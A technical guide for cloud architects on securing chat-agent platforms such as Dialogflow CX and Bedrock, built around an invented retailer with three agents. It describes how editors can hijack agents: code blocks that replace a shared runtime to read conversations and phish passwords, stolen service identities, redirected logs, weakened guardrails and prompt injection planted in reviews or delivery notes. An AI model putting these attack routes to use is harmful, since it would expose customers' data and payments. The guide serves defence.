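# Securing conversational agent platforms against hijacking and privilege escalation: a guide for cloud architects

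## How a conversational agent platform works and where an attacker can enter

A conversational agent platform is a managed cloud service on which companies build, host and connect chat or voice agents driven by a language model. Examples include Google's Dialogflow CX, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and ServiceNow's Virtual Agent. Companies use these agents for customer service and staff help desks, where they sometimes take actions such as cancelling an order, paying a refund or booking leave. To do this, an agent needs credentials, which are the keys and tokens a program uses to prove its identity to another program. An attacker who takes over the agent gains whatever access those credentials allow.

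The products differ in how much the customer writes. On Dialogflow CX, the customer enters instructions, tools and short pieces of code in a console, and Google's software does the rest. Google Cloud now describes a newer product, CX Agent Studio, as the evolution of Dialogflow CX and labels the earlier agents "legacy". AgentCore, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), hosts a program that the customer has written, which can use any framework and any model. On both platforms, a model works for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop, which is how *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agentic computing. A tool is a function or external service that the agent can call, such as a refund interface or a database query.

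### A retailer with three agents

Take an invented retailer with three agents in one cloud project, the container in which a provider groups a customer's resources and permissions.

| Agent | Users | Tools | Data within reach | Editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-and-refund assistant | The public | Order lookup, refund payment | Names, addresses, orders, courier notes | Three developers in the payments team |
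| HR assistant | Staff | Staff record lookup, leave booking, policy search | Salaries, absences, uploaded sick notes | Two HR systems analysts |
| Product FAQ bot | The public | Search over product pages | Product descriptions, manuals, customer reviews | Six marketing staff, two people at an outside agency |

Two cloud administrators can also edit all three agents, which makes 15 editors in total. The refund assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day. In 100 of them the shopper asks for a refund, and 8 of those requests are for more than £200. The FAQ bot handles neither money nor personal data, so the retailer has been relaxed about who maintains it, and 8 of the 15 editors work only on that bot.

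Such a setup is ordinary. Google Cloud offers a prebuilt component that authenticates a shopper, shows recent orders and offers refund methods, and a prebuilt shopping assistant that takes and cancels orders.

### One message from channel to reply

A shopper writes that her kettle arrived broken and she wants her £35 back. She sends the message through a channel, here the chat window on the retailer's website. The retailer's web server passes it to the platform with a session ID, which links the turns of one conversation. On Dialogflow CX, the retailer's own system generates that ID. Google Cloud keeps the session's data for 30 minutes after the last request by default, and the retailer can extend this to 24 hours. Transcripts can also be stored elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Conversation history* describes a tool for debugging agents that logs up to 500 turns per conversation and has its own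 permission.

The next step is to authenticate two callers, the web server and the shopper. The web server proves its identity to the platform with a cloud account. The shopper proves hers to the retailer by logging in or answering questions in the chat, and the platform often has only the identity that the retailer's server reports. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* states that AgentCore does not enforce which user belongs to which session, so the customer's back end must keep that record. A program that fetches tokens on a user's behalf can identify the user to AgentCore with either a signed token from an identity provider or a user ID sent as a plain string. AgentCore checks the token's issuer, signature and expiry, but it does not verify the string. AWS prefers the signed token for production and keeps the plain string for development, quick starts and companies that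 establish the user's identity before the request reaches AgentCore.

The message then reaches the orchestrator, also called the harness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes it as the layer that manages prompts, tool access and the flow of steps. The orchestrator combines the retailer's instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools and the new message into the text that the model will read. According to Google Cloud, a root agent in CX Agent Studio can also hand work to sub-agents.

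Agents can run code alongside their instructions. Google Cloud's *Code blocks* describes inline Python that an editor can attach to a Dialogflow agent. This code runs before the model chooses its next action or before it carries one out. It can queue actions that take precedence over the model's choice. It can also call a tool directly, in which case the model never receives the result. Google says code blocks cannot make remote calls or store data themselves, but they can do both through tools, so in practice they are limited by which tools are attached to the agent.

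The model uses the assembled text to produce either a reply to the shopper or a request to call a tool. It is probabilistic, so the same input can yield different outputs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model acts as the guard and correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can focus on the remaining 1%. A rule that must hold every time, such as a ceiling on refunds, therefore has to be enforced outside the model.

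Suppose the model asks for an order lookup. Google Cloud's *Playbook tools* sets out several kinds of tool for Dialogflow, and they differ in where the call runs:

- An OpenAPI tool calls a web interface from a description that the editor supplies. By default Google's side makes the call.
- A connector tool creates, reads, updates or deletes records in a business system such as Salesforce, and many connectors also accept whole database queries.
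- A function tool always runs on the customer's side. The session pauses until the customer's program returns the result.

A data store tool searches documents, and Code Interpreter writes and runs code. For OpenAPI tools, the model normally fills in the arguments from the conversation. An editor can instead bind an argument to a session parameter that the retailer's system has set, such as the logged-in customer's number. If that parameter is missing, the tool receives the model's value instead, so a builder who relies on the binding has to make sure the parameter is always set.

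The order system accepts requests only from authenticated callers, so the agent's runtime acts under a cloud account called its service identity. AWS calls it an execution role. Google's default is a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages. When the refund assistant looks up the kettle, the request comes from this account, regardless of who is typing in the chat window. On Dialogflow CX, an editor can also choose a service account that the customer created, an API key, or a token from an outside identity service. Google Cloud recommends keeping such secrets in Secret Manager, its credential store, and since 15 August 2025 exported agents no longer contain them in readable form.

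Some agents run code while handling a request, for example to total a refund across several items. In CX Agent Studio, Google Cloud runs Python tools in a sandbox (a closed environment with restricted abilities) and limits which modules they can import. In AgentCore, AWS by default gives each session its own microVM, a small virtual machine with separate processor, memory and files. AWS shuts the microVM down after 15 minutes of inactivity or 8 hours in total, unless the customer changes those limits. Each microVM has a metadata service, an address where programs inside it can fetch the machine's credentials. AWS warns that any program in the microVM can use this service. A script that only adds up prices can therefore obtain the same credentials as the code that pays refunds.

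The tool's result goes back into the text, so a courier's note on the kettle order is now in the same text as the retailer's instructions. The model then either calls another tool or writes a reply. The orchestrator returns the reply to the web server, and the shopper's browser displays it along with any links it contains.

### What the provider runs and what the customer answers for

Under AWS's published division of responsibilities for AgentCore Runtime, AWS handles the hardware, the isolation between microVMs, operating system kernel patches, the network infrastructure and availability. AWS also patches the language runtime if the customer uploads code directly, but customers who supply a container image must rebuild it to patch the runtime. The customer is responsible for the agent's code and libraries, permissions, network settings and the link between sessions and users. The customer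 is also responsible for validating input and preventing prompt injection, even with the managed harness, where AWS supplies the orchestrator, because the harness adds no security layer between the caller and the microVM.

These duties depend on the product chosen. AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* describes a second way to run AgentCore, on machines that AWS manages inside the customer's own account. That option has a different security and encryption model, so the microVM list of duties would be wrong for it.

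On Dialogflow CX, customers can see less of the path because Google operates the orchestrator and the environment where code blocks run. Customers can configure these parts but must largely rely on Google's assurance that they are isolated. Administrators can also overlook the service agent, the account under which the conversational agents act. Google Cloud creates service agents outside the customer's project, and the console's permissions page omits them unless the administrator ticks a box to include them. The retailer's three conversational agents would share one service agent because the account is scoped to the project.

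### Control plane and runtime

Everything in the kettle conversation happened in the runtime, the machines and processes that serve conversations and run the agent's tools and code. People and programs create, edit, import and publish agents through a set of interfaces called the control plane. AWS gives the runtime and the control plane separate network endpoints. Its *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* also lists the permissions for creating an agent separately from those of the execution role that the agent runs under.

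Google Cloud's *Access control* describes roles that separate session access, which lets a program take part in conversations, from edit access, which lets its holder create, change and delete resources. The retailer's web server needs only session access. For people, Dialogflow CX offers narrow roles, such as one that covers only webhooks (web addresses that the agent calls during a conversation), and an administrator can limit a role to a single agent. Broad roles need more caution, because the general Editor role on a project gives edit access to every Dialogflow agent in it, as well as everything else in the project.

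From here on, "edit permission" means the right to change any part of an agent's configuration: its instructions, code, tools, webhooks, connections or safeguards. Non-human holders include deployment pipelines that publish new versions automatically, and whoever controls such a pipeline can use its permission.

The separation between the two planes is limited because the runtime uses the service identity to carry out configuration that an editor writes in the control plane. A change that looks like a wording edit in the console can therefore become an action by an account with far wider rights than the editor's.

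### Hijacking, escalation and related terms

Hijacking means making an agent serve an attacker's purpose, through its configuration, the content it reads or a false caller identity. For example, an attacker could rewrite the FAQ bot's instructions so that it asks shoppers for their card numbers.

Privilege escalation means gaining the ability to do more than one's granted rights allow. A marketing employee who is allowed to edit the FAQ bot and uses that access to reach staff salaries has escalated privileges. Hijacking and escalation can occur separately. For example, a shopper who persuades the refund assistant to pay an undeserved £35 has briefly hijacked it without needing new rights, because the assistant could already issue refunds.

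A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than its caller and is induced to use them for the caller. Suppose the retailer hosts its refund function in the same Google project as the agents. According to Google Cloud, the Dialogflow service agent needs no further permission to call a function there. An FAQ bot editor who isn't allowed to call the refund function directly could then add it to the bot as a tool, and the function would receive a valid token from a permitted account. Unless the function makes further checks, it would issue the refund. Google requires a specific permission to attach a customer-made service account to a tool, but its page states no such requirement for the service agent. Webhooks also use a service agent token by default when the editor specifies nothing, according to Google Cloud's *Dialogflow v3 API*.

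Prompt injection is text in a message, document or tool result that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. The Frontier Model Forum calls it direct when the user types the text and indirect when the text is in something the agent retrieves. A customer review that tells the FAQ bot to recommend a different shop would be an indirect injection.

### Three entrances

An attacker can enter through an edit permission, through content the agent reads, or as a caller with a false identity. Researchers have demonstrated all three on commercial platforms.

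An attacker with edit permission may be a dishonest employee or an outsider using a stolen password. At the retailer, 15 people have edit permission, and the easiest target is probably someone at the marketing agency, whose accounts the retailer does not manage. How much an attacker can reach through the FAQ bot depends less on the bot's purpose than on what the platform lets a new tool or a few lines of code do.

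An attacker can plant instructions in content without an account. Anyone can open a chat with the refund assistant or post a product review, and a courier can type into a delivery note. This material is hard to screen because agents also take legitimate instructions from what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of tool documentation, which has to change an agent's behaviour if the agent is to use the tool. They distinguish helpful text from an attack by where it came from and how large a change it causes, but current agents are poorly equipped to establish where text came from. The damage depends on which tools the agent has. The same injected sentence might make the FAQ bot give bad advice and the refund assistant pay out money.

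An attacker can pose as another user because the platform can identify the web server that calls it but not the person behind the request. If the retailer's server copies an employee number from the browser into its request to the HR assistant, a member of staff can type in a colleague's number and ask about that colleague's salary. The answer goes to the wrong person even if the model follows its instructions perfectly. AWS tells customers to derive the user ID from the login that the server has verified, never from a value the client supplies. Session IDs need the same care, because a server that accepts one from the browser as proof of identity could let a stranger into someone else's conversation and expose the order details in it.

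## What a permission to edit an agent can do

Suppose an attacker steals the password of someone at the retailer's marketing agency. The account can edit only the FAQ bot, which answers questions about products. The attacker could make the bot give shoppers wrong or abusive answers until somebody notices, and might also gain access to data from other agents in the project. Starting with comparable rights on Google's platforms, one research team reached the live conversations of other agents, and another obtained credentials that could read all the chat sessions in a project.

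An editor can hijack an agent just by rewriting its instructions, but the agent's tools and permissions stay the same. Other edits add capabilities or remove a limit. These edits are easier to judge by their effect than by the console screen used to make them, and five kinds matter most.

| Kind of edit | What the editor changes | What could follow at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Adding code | A code block, or the program behind a tool | The code reads shoppers' conversations or collects the runtime's credentials |
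| Choosing an identity | The account that a tool or webhook uses to authenticate | The FAQ bot calls the refund function as an account that may pay refunds |
| Redirecting data | A webhook address, a log destination, a step in a workflow | Copies of names and addresses go to an outside server |
| Removing a safeguard | A content filter, an injection check, a business rule | The refund assistant obeys a planted instruction that a filter would have caught |
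| Importing a package | A whole playbook or agent, loaded from a file | Several of these changes arrive in one step |

The kinds overlap, since an attacker who adds code usually does so to redirect data or borrow an identity.

### Adding code: Rogue Agent

Dialogflow CX agents can follow playbooks, which are written instructions for handling part of a conversation. An editor can attach Python code blocks to a playbook. *Rogue Agent* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes what one code block could do, based on tests in the company's own Google Cloud environment. The attacker needed a single permission, `dialogflow.playbooks.update`, which an administrator can grant for one agent only.

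Google ran the code blocks in Cloud Run, its service for hosting programs, in an environment that Google managed and customers could neither see nor configure. All the agents in a project that used code blocks shared that environment. Varonis found no restrictions on what the Python could do. The file system was writable, and the code ran under a user account with enough rights to change system files, including the program that executed every agent's code blocks. An attacker could therefore use a code block on one agent to replace that program, and the attacker's version would then run whenever any agent in the environment used a code block.

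The failed trust assumption was that an edit to one agent affects only that agent. Google's permission system enforced this limit in the console, where an editor of the FAQ bot had no permission to open the refund assistant. But both agents' code ran in the same environment with no isolation between them, so the limit did not hold at runtime.

The replaced program could read the full history of each conversation and its session ID. It could also make the agent send any text the attacker chose, which the user would take for the model's own reply. Varonis describes an attack in which the agent asks users to log in again and the attacker reads their passwords from the conversation. At the retailer, an attacker with the stolen agency account could have shown such a request to staff using the HR assistant, if that assistant used code blocks. The Hacker News, a security news site, points out that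 the attack did not touch the model. A filter that screens users' messages for prompt injection would not have stopped it.

The attacker could put the original code block back, making the console look normal while the replacement program kept running. Restoring the agent's last good version, a sensible first response to tampering, would therefore not have stopped the attack. Cloud Logging, Google's log service, recorded neither the program's replacement nor the injected code. Varonis does not say how long the replacement program survived, which probably depended on how often Google restarted the environment.

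#### Two further weaknesses in the same environment

Varonis also reported two weaknesses that, according to The Hacker News, did not require replacing any file. The more serious one involved VPC Service Controls, Google's network perimeter that blocks managed services inside it from passing data to projects or networks outside. The environment for code blocks sat outside the customer's perimeter and had unrestricted internet access, so a company was exposed even if it had set up the perimeter correctly. From an agent inside a perimeter, Varonis sent data to an external server and received commands back.

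The other weakness was that code blocks could fetch credentials from the metadata service. These credentials belonged to a low-privileged account that Google managed, so they did not give access to the customer's data. Varonis worried that an attacker could have used them to move around inside Google's project if Google had given that account more rights.

Before the fix, code blocks could make remote calls and store data by themselves, contrary to Google's documentation. The retailer could not have discovered this by inspecting its own configuration, but a short test from a code block would have revealed the open network.

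#### How far the finding goes

Exploiting Rogue Agent required an insider or a stolen account, and the attack affected only agents that run code blocks. Varonis says at one point that an attacker could take over every agent in the project, but the mechanism it describes has this limit, and The Hacker News reports it too.

The details come from one company's account. eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* (2026) found no standalone Google advisory or CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws), and it attributes the claim that the flaw reached across agents to Varonis alone. But Google has confirmed the underlying issue and fixed it in two stages, so the core of the finding is credible.

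Google introduced code blocks on 24 April 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Dialogflow CX release notes*. Playbooks already existed, so people who could edit them presumably gained the ability to run Python that day without a change of role. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June 2026, and Varonis published its findings on 7 July. If the environment had the same design from the start, the weakness existed for about 14 months.

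Neither company knows of any attack that used the flaw. Google told Axios that it had fully mitigated the issue and that customers did not need to do anything (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026). Customers' own logs would not have shown the replaced program, so that reassurance depends largely on what Google could see.

Varonis nevertheless writes that it and Google recommend an audit of past playbook changes. The two positions are compatible, since a customer has nothing to patch but may still want to know whether anyone got in before June 2026. Varonis suggests three checks:

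- Look in the audit logs for playbook updates by unusual users, from unusual addresses or at unusual times.
- Read the error messages of failed requests, because a malicious code block may have caused some of them.
- Read every code block now in place and confirm that someone approved it.

These checks can show that the agency's account changed a playbook at 3 a.m., but may not show what it changed, because Cloud Logging does not record the exact configuration.

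Now that the flaw is fixed, the remaining control is to treat `dialogflow.playbooks.update` as permission to run code and grant it only to people the retailer would trust to do that. Putting an HR assistant in a separate project would also have helped. Google shared the environment within a project, so according to Varonis' account, the FAQ bot could not have reached the assistant.

### Code that takes the agent's identity

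Some platforms exist to run the customer's code. Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine hosts agents that customers write in Python, much as AgentCore does at AWS. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026), of the security company XM Cyber, tested what a person could gain from `aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update`, the permission to update such an agent.

Someone with permission to edit an existing agent updated it so that one of its tools contained their own code. The code ran the next time somebody triggered the tool, which an ordinary user could do by asking a question. It then fetched the credentials of the agent's service identity from the metadata service. By default, that identity could read all chat sessions, the memories that agents keep between conversations, and files in the project's storage buckets. The person making the update needed none of those rights, nor any storage permission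 to upload the code.

This is a confused deputy problem, and the failed assumption differs from the one behind Rogue Agent. The uploaded program ran, as expected, and stayed inside its own machine. But permission to update an agent also gave access to everything the agent's identity could reach, and an administrator who grants that permission may never have checked what the identity can reach.

Google replied that the service was "working as intended", though it forwarded the report to its product team. Shparaga and Hasson describe the default as unchanged in January 2026. According to NCNONLINE's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Identifies Security Risks in Google Cloud*, researchers at Palo Alto Networks later reported related risks in Agent Engine, and Google responded by clarifying its documentation. An architect should treat the risk as unresolved. The remedies are to restrict the update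 permission tightly and to replace the default identity with a dedicated account that has only the rights the agent needs.

Shparaga and Hasson found that even a read-only role can allow someone to change data. Ray on Vertex AI, a neighbouring service, runs machine learning jobs across a group of machines. Someone with the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role could open a session with full administrative control on the group's main machine and take the credentials there. With them, that person could read and change data in storage buckets and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, but could not change permissions. Google's reply covered this case as well. Ray does not serve chatbots, but a retailer that runs it in the same project and gives an outside auditor the Viewer role would also be giving the auditor a way to change the retailer's data.

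Some people can add code to an agent without any permission on the agent itself. Bedrock agents often run their tool calls through Lambda, AWS's service for running small functions. Anyone who can update the Lambda function, or a library it loads, can change what the agent's tool does. The retailer's count of 15 editors would miss these people. Shparaga's article in The Hacker News (2026) describes XM Cyber's research on Bedrock and points to a longer XM Cyber study, *Building and Scaling Secure Agentic AI Applications in AWS Bedrock*.

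### Choosing an identity

An editor can sometimes act under another identity without writing any code, by choosing how a tool or webhook authenticates. Google has fixed two flaws in Dialogflow CX that arose from this choice.

The first is CVE-2025-12952, which let developers with permission to edit webhooks make a webhook authenticate with the Dialogflow service agent's access token. NIST's *CVE-2025-12952 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes this as escalation from agent level to project level. The attacker could manage resources in services associated with the project and run up unexpected costs. Google rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in February 2025, so customers did not need to take any action.

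Tenable, another security company, reported a similar problem in tools in its advisory *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* (TRA-2025-48). Anyone who could edit a tool could make it send the service agent's ID token to an address they chose. This let them call programs hosted on Cloud Functions and Cloud Run that they had no permission to call.

The two descriptions are close enough that a reader might take them for one flaw with two numbers. The details argue against it.

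| | CVE-2025-12952 | TRA-2025-48 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission needed | Editing webhooks | Editing tools |
| Credential borrowed | Access token | ID token |
| Credited finder | "asterfiester" | Liv Matan of Tenable |
| Reported to Google | No date published | 10 June 2025 |
| Fixed | February 2025 | 11 October 2025 |
| Published | 10 December 2025 | 23 October 2025 |

Tenable's finding and the webhook flaw are almost certainly separate flaws, although neither Google nor Tenable has said so. The best evidence is the dates. Tenable reported its finding four months after Google had fixed the webhook flaw, and Google accepted the report, paid a bounty and worked on a mitigation until the autumn.

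They share the assumption that someone trusted to edit part of an agent can also be trusted to use the service agent's authority. Google's first fix seems to have addressed one kind of token without changing that assumption. An access token gives access to Google's own APIs, whereas an ID token only proves the caller's identity to the receiving program. GCVE's public record of the webhook flaw, *Privilege Escalation in Dialogflow CX via Webhook Admin Role* (2025), links to a Google release note of 12 June 2025 announcing the end of service agent access tokens for webhooks and tools. Tenable had reported the ID token problem two days earlier.

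The severity of the second flaw is less clear. Tenable calls it critical in its summary and refers to taking over the service agent, but rates the risk as low in the same advisory. Tenable demonstrates only that an editor could call functions otherwise unavailable to them, which is narrower than a takeover. For the retailer, those calls could still include issuing refunds.

Tenable says Google has fixed the issue but doesn't say what Google changed. Google's documentation still describes the service agent as able to call a function in the same project without further permission, so the retailer should not assume the fix protects its refund function. Since October 2025, Google has let customers choose their own service account for tools and webhooks. The retailer can create a service account used only by the refund assistant, have the refund function reject every other caller, and decide separately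 who may attach that account to a tool.

### Redirecting data

XM Cyber's work on Bedrock has the clearest examples of edits that send data elsewhere. Bedrock Flows let a customer set the steps of a task in a fixed order. Someone with permission to update a flow can insert a step that copies the inputs and outputs to storage outside the company, and the flow still works. If the retailer handled refunds this way, the shopper with the broken kettle would get her £35 and have no reason to complain, but each request would also send a copy of her name and address to the outside storage.

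An attacker can redirect logs in the same way. Bedrock can record every prompt for auditing, and anyone allowed to change the logging configuration can send those records to their own storage bucket. This can be more useful for theft than control of any single agent, because it exposes the prompts of every application whose calls Bedrock logs under that configuration, yet many companies would regard the permission as a routine administrative right. A related permission, to delete stored log entries, lets an attacker remove the traces of earlier misuse.

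The Bedrock permissions described in the article work as AWS designed them, so customers have no patch to wait for, and the defence is to limit who holds them. XM Cyber says it validated all eight attack routes but names no company attacked through them. It also sells tools for mapping such routes, which is a reason to treat its broader warnings with caution, though anyone can check the permissions against AWS's documentation.

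### Removing a safeguard

Bedrock's guardrails are filters that block harmful content, catch prompt injection and remove personal data from text. XM Cyber notes that one permission lets its holder lower a guardrail's thresholds or remove its restrictions, and another lets its holder delete the guardrail. *Novel Bedrock Attack Techniques*, a 2026 conference talk by Parizer and Peleg of Varonis, also covered the abuse of guardrails and privilege escalation in AgentCore.

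Weakening a filter does no harm until someone sends text it would have blocked. A reviewer who sees only the filter change may take it for routine tuning, because developers do loosen filters that block too many honest customers. At the retailer, one person could lower the refund assistant's injection filter on Monday, then order a kettle on Tuesday with malicious instructions in the delivery note.

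Dialogflow has similar settings. Google added controls against prompt injection to the agent settings in September 2025. In October it made the previously restricted "Block none" safety setting generally available. An administrator who last reviewed the retailer's roles before then may not know that this option exists.

Business rules are also vulnerable if an agent's editors can change them. A Bedrock flow can contain conditions, for example that a refund above £200 needs a check. XM Cyber notes that permission to update a flow is enough to change such a condition and bypass the check. This is a reason to enforce the refund limit outside both the model and the agent's configuration. If the payment system rejects unapproved refunds over £200, no edit to the agent can raise the limit.

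Bedrock customers can keep prompt templates in one place and use them across many applications. Someone who edits a shared template can instruct every application that uses it to ignore earlier instructions about personal data. According to XM Cyber, the edit does not trigger a new deployment, so deployment monitoring may miss it.

### Importing a package

Teams often build an agent in a test project, then export it to a file and import that file into production. An import can bring in code, tools, webhook addresses and authentication settings at once. The platform should check that the person importing the file has permission to make each of these changes by hand.

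Dialogflow CX lacked such an authorization check on playbook imports, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-4764 Detail* (2026). A logged-in user with certain roles could import a specially prepared playbook, gain further rights and potentially take over the whole Google Cloud project. At the retailer, a takeover would have given the attacker control of all three agents, the refund function and everything else in the project.

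Google rated this flaw 9.4. It judged that attackers could exploit both the import and webhook flaws with only low privileges and no help from a victim. Its ratings for the two differ only in the effect on systems beyond Dialogflow, which it scored as highly damaging for the import flaw and harmless for the webhook flaw. That is a little surprising, because the webhook flaw also gave access at project level. NIST has published no assessment of either flaw.

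Google fixed the import flaw on 15 March 2026, and customers did not have to act. It announced the fix on 7 May in Google Cloud's *Dialogflow* release notes, and the CVE followed on 11 June. Lutra Security's *Privilege Escalation in Dialogflow CX via Playbook Import* (2026) credits Sreeram KL with reporting the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, according to GCVE's *Privilege Escalation in Dialogflow CX via Playbook Import* (2026), but judged that attackers could automate an attack. Google's description leaves out which roles the attacker needed and which part of the import bypassed the check, so a customer cannot tell which of its editors could have used the flaw.

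Google published this CVE in the same month that it finished fixing Rogue Agent, which never received a CVE. A security team that follows only the CVE catalogue would have read about the import flaw but not about Rogue Agent.

A tampered file can pass every check if the person importing it has broad enough rights. Suppose the agency sends a finished playbook for the FAQ bot and one of the retailer's two cloud administrators imports it. The platform checks the contents against the administrator's rights, which cover all three agents and probably much else, so the import can succeed even if the attacker from the start of this section has altered the file. The administrator, or someone who can read Python, has to review the code blocks, webhook addresses and identity settings before the import, and the retailer should make that review a condition of accepting work from the agency.

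## How to assess what a platform trusts when its configuration changes

Before building anything on Dialogflow CX, the retailer could have asked whether someone who edits the FAQ bot can affect the HR assistant. Until June 2026, they could if both agents used code blocks, because of a shared environment that customers could not see. An architect can ask the same question about any platform before adopting it. Answering it means listing the operations that change an agent, finding out what each one can affect, and testing the answers that money or personal data depends on.

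### Listing the operations

Edits in the console are the obvious entries. Other operations have names that sound like housekeeping, and an architect can easily leave them out.

| Operation | On Dialogflow CX | What an architect may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Changing a playbook, flow, webhook, tool or safety setting | Google has separate roles for flows, environments and webhooks, so two "editors" may hold quite different rights |
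| Import | Loading a playbook or a whole agent from a file | One file can make changes that would take several permissions by hand |
| Restore | Returning to a saved version, or loading the agent from a Git code repository | An old version can bring back a webhook address that someone removed for good reason |
| Share | Giving a colleague a role on one agent | The person who shares the agent controls access to much more than that agent |
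| Connect | Attaching a data store, a business system or a chat channel | A new connection brings in new content or new callers |
| Publish | Choosing which version customers reach | A tester may be able to put an unreviewed version in front of shoppers |
| Change something outside the agent | Updating the function behind a tool, or a library it loads | The people who do this may have no role on the agent at all |

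The provider's catalogue of permissions is a better starting point than the console's menus, because each permission controls an operation. In Google Cloud, for example, an administrator can search the catalogue for every permission that begins with `dialogflow.tools` and build a custom role from the results.

An administrator needs the Project IAM Admin role to open a single agent's sharing settings in the console, and that role governs access across the whole project. So the retailer cannot let a marketing manager share the FAQ bot through the console without also giving that manager control over access to the HR assistant. Google lets the administrator set an expiry date on a role, which suits an outside agency on a fixed contract.

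The list also goes out of date. Google's Dialogflow library for the Go programming language added playbook import, playbook export and the restoring of playbook versions in a single release in October 2025, according to its release notes, *github googleapis/google-cloud-go dialogflow/v1.70.0* (2025), so a list drawn up from the library a month earlier would have lacked all three. Some changes never appear on any list. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, warns that tools and agents can load new software packages while they run. An agent's behaviour can therefore change without anyone at the company touching it.

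### Seven questions about each operation

The architect then asks the same seven questions about every operation on the list. The answers below are for one operation, giving the FAQ bot a tool that calls a web interface.

| Question | Answer for a new tool on the FAQ bot | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can it cause to run? | A call to whatever web interface the editor describes | Documentation |
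| Under which identity? | Possibly the project's service agent, which all three agents share | Documentation, then a test |
| On whose machines? | Google's by default | Documentation |
| Alongside which other agents? | Unknown | A question to Google, then a test |
| With what outbound access? | At least to the address in the tool's description | A test with the service perimeter switched on |
| Does the effect survive a revert? | The tool disappears, but a refund it has triggered stays paid | Reasoning, then a test |
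| What does the log record? | Probably who made the change and when, perhaps not the old and new settings | A test |

"Unknown" is an acceptable entry at this stage, because an architect who enters a guess is likely to forget later that it was one.

Dialogflow handles the identity question well for requests that read or write files in Cloud Storage, Google's file store. Google Cloud requires the caller to have permission for the files as well as for Dialogflow, so an editor cannot use Dialogflow to reach files that they could not open directly. The architect should find out which other operations check both the caller's permissions and which check only those of the service agent.

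The timing of permission checks also matters. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical company whose agent sorts support tickets and looks up customer accounts. The company gives a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up, and the agent keeps relying on that decision. An attacker who takes over the component can then call sensitive account functions and, because separation is weak, move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The retailer has a similar arrangement, so its architect should ask whether the platform checks permissions at every call or only when a session or program starts.

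Questions about reverting also need to be specific, because "revert" can mean several things. Restoring an old version changes the configuration but may leave files and running programs in the runtime untouched, as it would have with Rogue Agent. It also cannot recall data that has already left the platform.

### The containment test

The answers to the seven questions can be condensed into one comparison. Let *p* be a permission. Write *G(p)* for the set of resources on which an administrator has granted it, and *E(p)* for the set of resources that somebody can affect by using it. The permission is contained if

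*E(p)* ⊆ *G(p)*

In words, using the permission affects only the resources on which the administrator granted it. Anything in *E(p)* but outside *G(p)* is a gap that the company has to close or knowingly accept.

In the case of the stolen agency account before June 2026, the administrator had granted the account playbook editing on the FAQ bot alone, so *G(p)* contained only that bot. If all three agents used code blocks, *E(p)* contained all three, and the gap was the refund assistant and the HR assistant.

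"Affect" has to include reading, because leaking a salary is as much an effect as changing it. Each resource also needs an action written next to it. For example, a read-only role gave full control of a Ray cluster at Google. If both sets listed only "the cluster", that permission would look contained. Listing "the cluster, view" in *G(p)* and "the cluster, full control" in *E(p)* shows the gap.

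Someone who holds two permissions, *p* and *q*, can also reach resources that neither permission reaches alone, so *E({p, q})* can contain more than *E(p)* and *E(q)* combined. For example, code blocks are meant to make remote calls only through tools, so someone who can edit code blocks but not tools can use only the existing tools. Someone who can edit both can attach a new tool and then call it from code. Testing every combination of permissions would take too long, so the architect should test the combinations that real job roles contain.

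The test has two limits. First, a permission can pass because an administrator granted it far too widely, since a large *G(p)* contains almost anything. Second, *G(p)* grows when the customer's administrator grants something, but *E(p)* can grow when the provider releases a feature, as it did when code blocks let playbook editors run Python.

### The test applied to the retailer

Suppose every editor may change their own agent's playbooks and tools. Suppose also that the refund function runs in the same project and accepts any caller with a valid token from a permitted account. The two HR analysts may see salaries and absences in their normal work, but company policy bars them from seeing sick notes.

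| Permission and holder | *G(p)* | *E(p)* | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the FAQ bot's playbooks: six marketing staff, two agency staff | FAQ bot | FAQ bot and its product search | None known since Google's fix | Test for a shared runtime, then accept |
| Add tools to the FAQ bot: the same eight people | FAQ bot | FAQ bot, refund function | Refund payments | Close |
| Edit the refund assistant's playbooks: three developers | Refund assistant | Refund assistant, order records, refund payments | Order records, refund payments | Accept, with limits in the payment system |
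| Edit the HR assistant's tools: two analysts | HR assistant | HR assistant, staff records, refund function | Sick notes, refund payments | Close |
| Open conversations: the retailer's public web server, with a project-wide role | Conversations with all three agents | The same | None | Narrow the grant |
| Import a playbook: two cloud administrators | Everything in the project | The same | None | Review the file before import |

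The Varonis finding would have changed the first row. The retailer has no particular reason to doubt Google's fix, but eight people hold this permission and two of them work for another company, so a test is worth the small effort.

The second row is another confused deputy problem. An FAQ bot editor may be able to call the refund function through the shared service agent, and the HR analysts could do the same from their own agent. The retailer meant only five people, the three developers and two administrators, to be able to cause a refund through configuration, but all 15 editors might be able to. The gap closes in both rows if the refund function accepts only a dedicated service account that the payments team controls.

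No sensible redesign would remove the gap in the third row. The refund assistant exists to pay refunds, so whoever writes its instructions can influence payments without holding any rights in the payment system. Almost any agent with a useful tool will fail the test in the same way. The retailer can accept the gap once the payment system enforces the £200 limit on each payment. It should also cap the daily total, because a developer could still arrange many payments of £199.

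The HR assistant needs the dates of an absence to book leave, but not the doctor's note. If the retailer gives the staff record lookup an account that cannot open doctors' notes, neither an analyst nor a hijacked assistant can read them through that tool.

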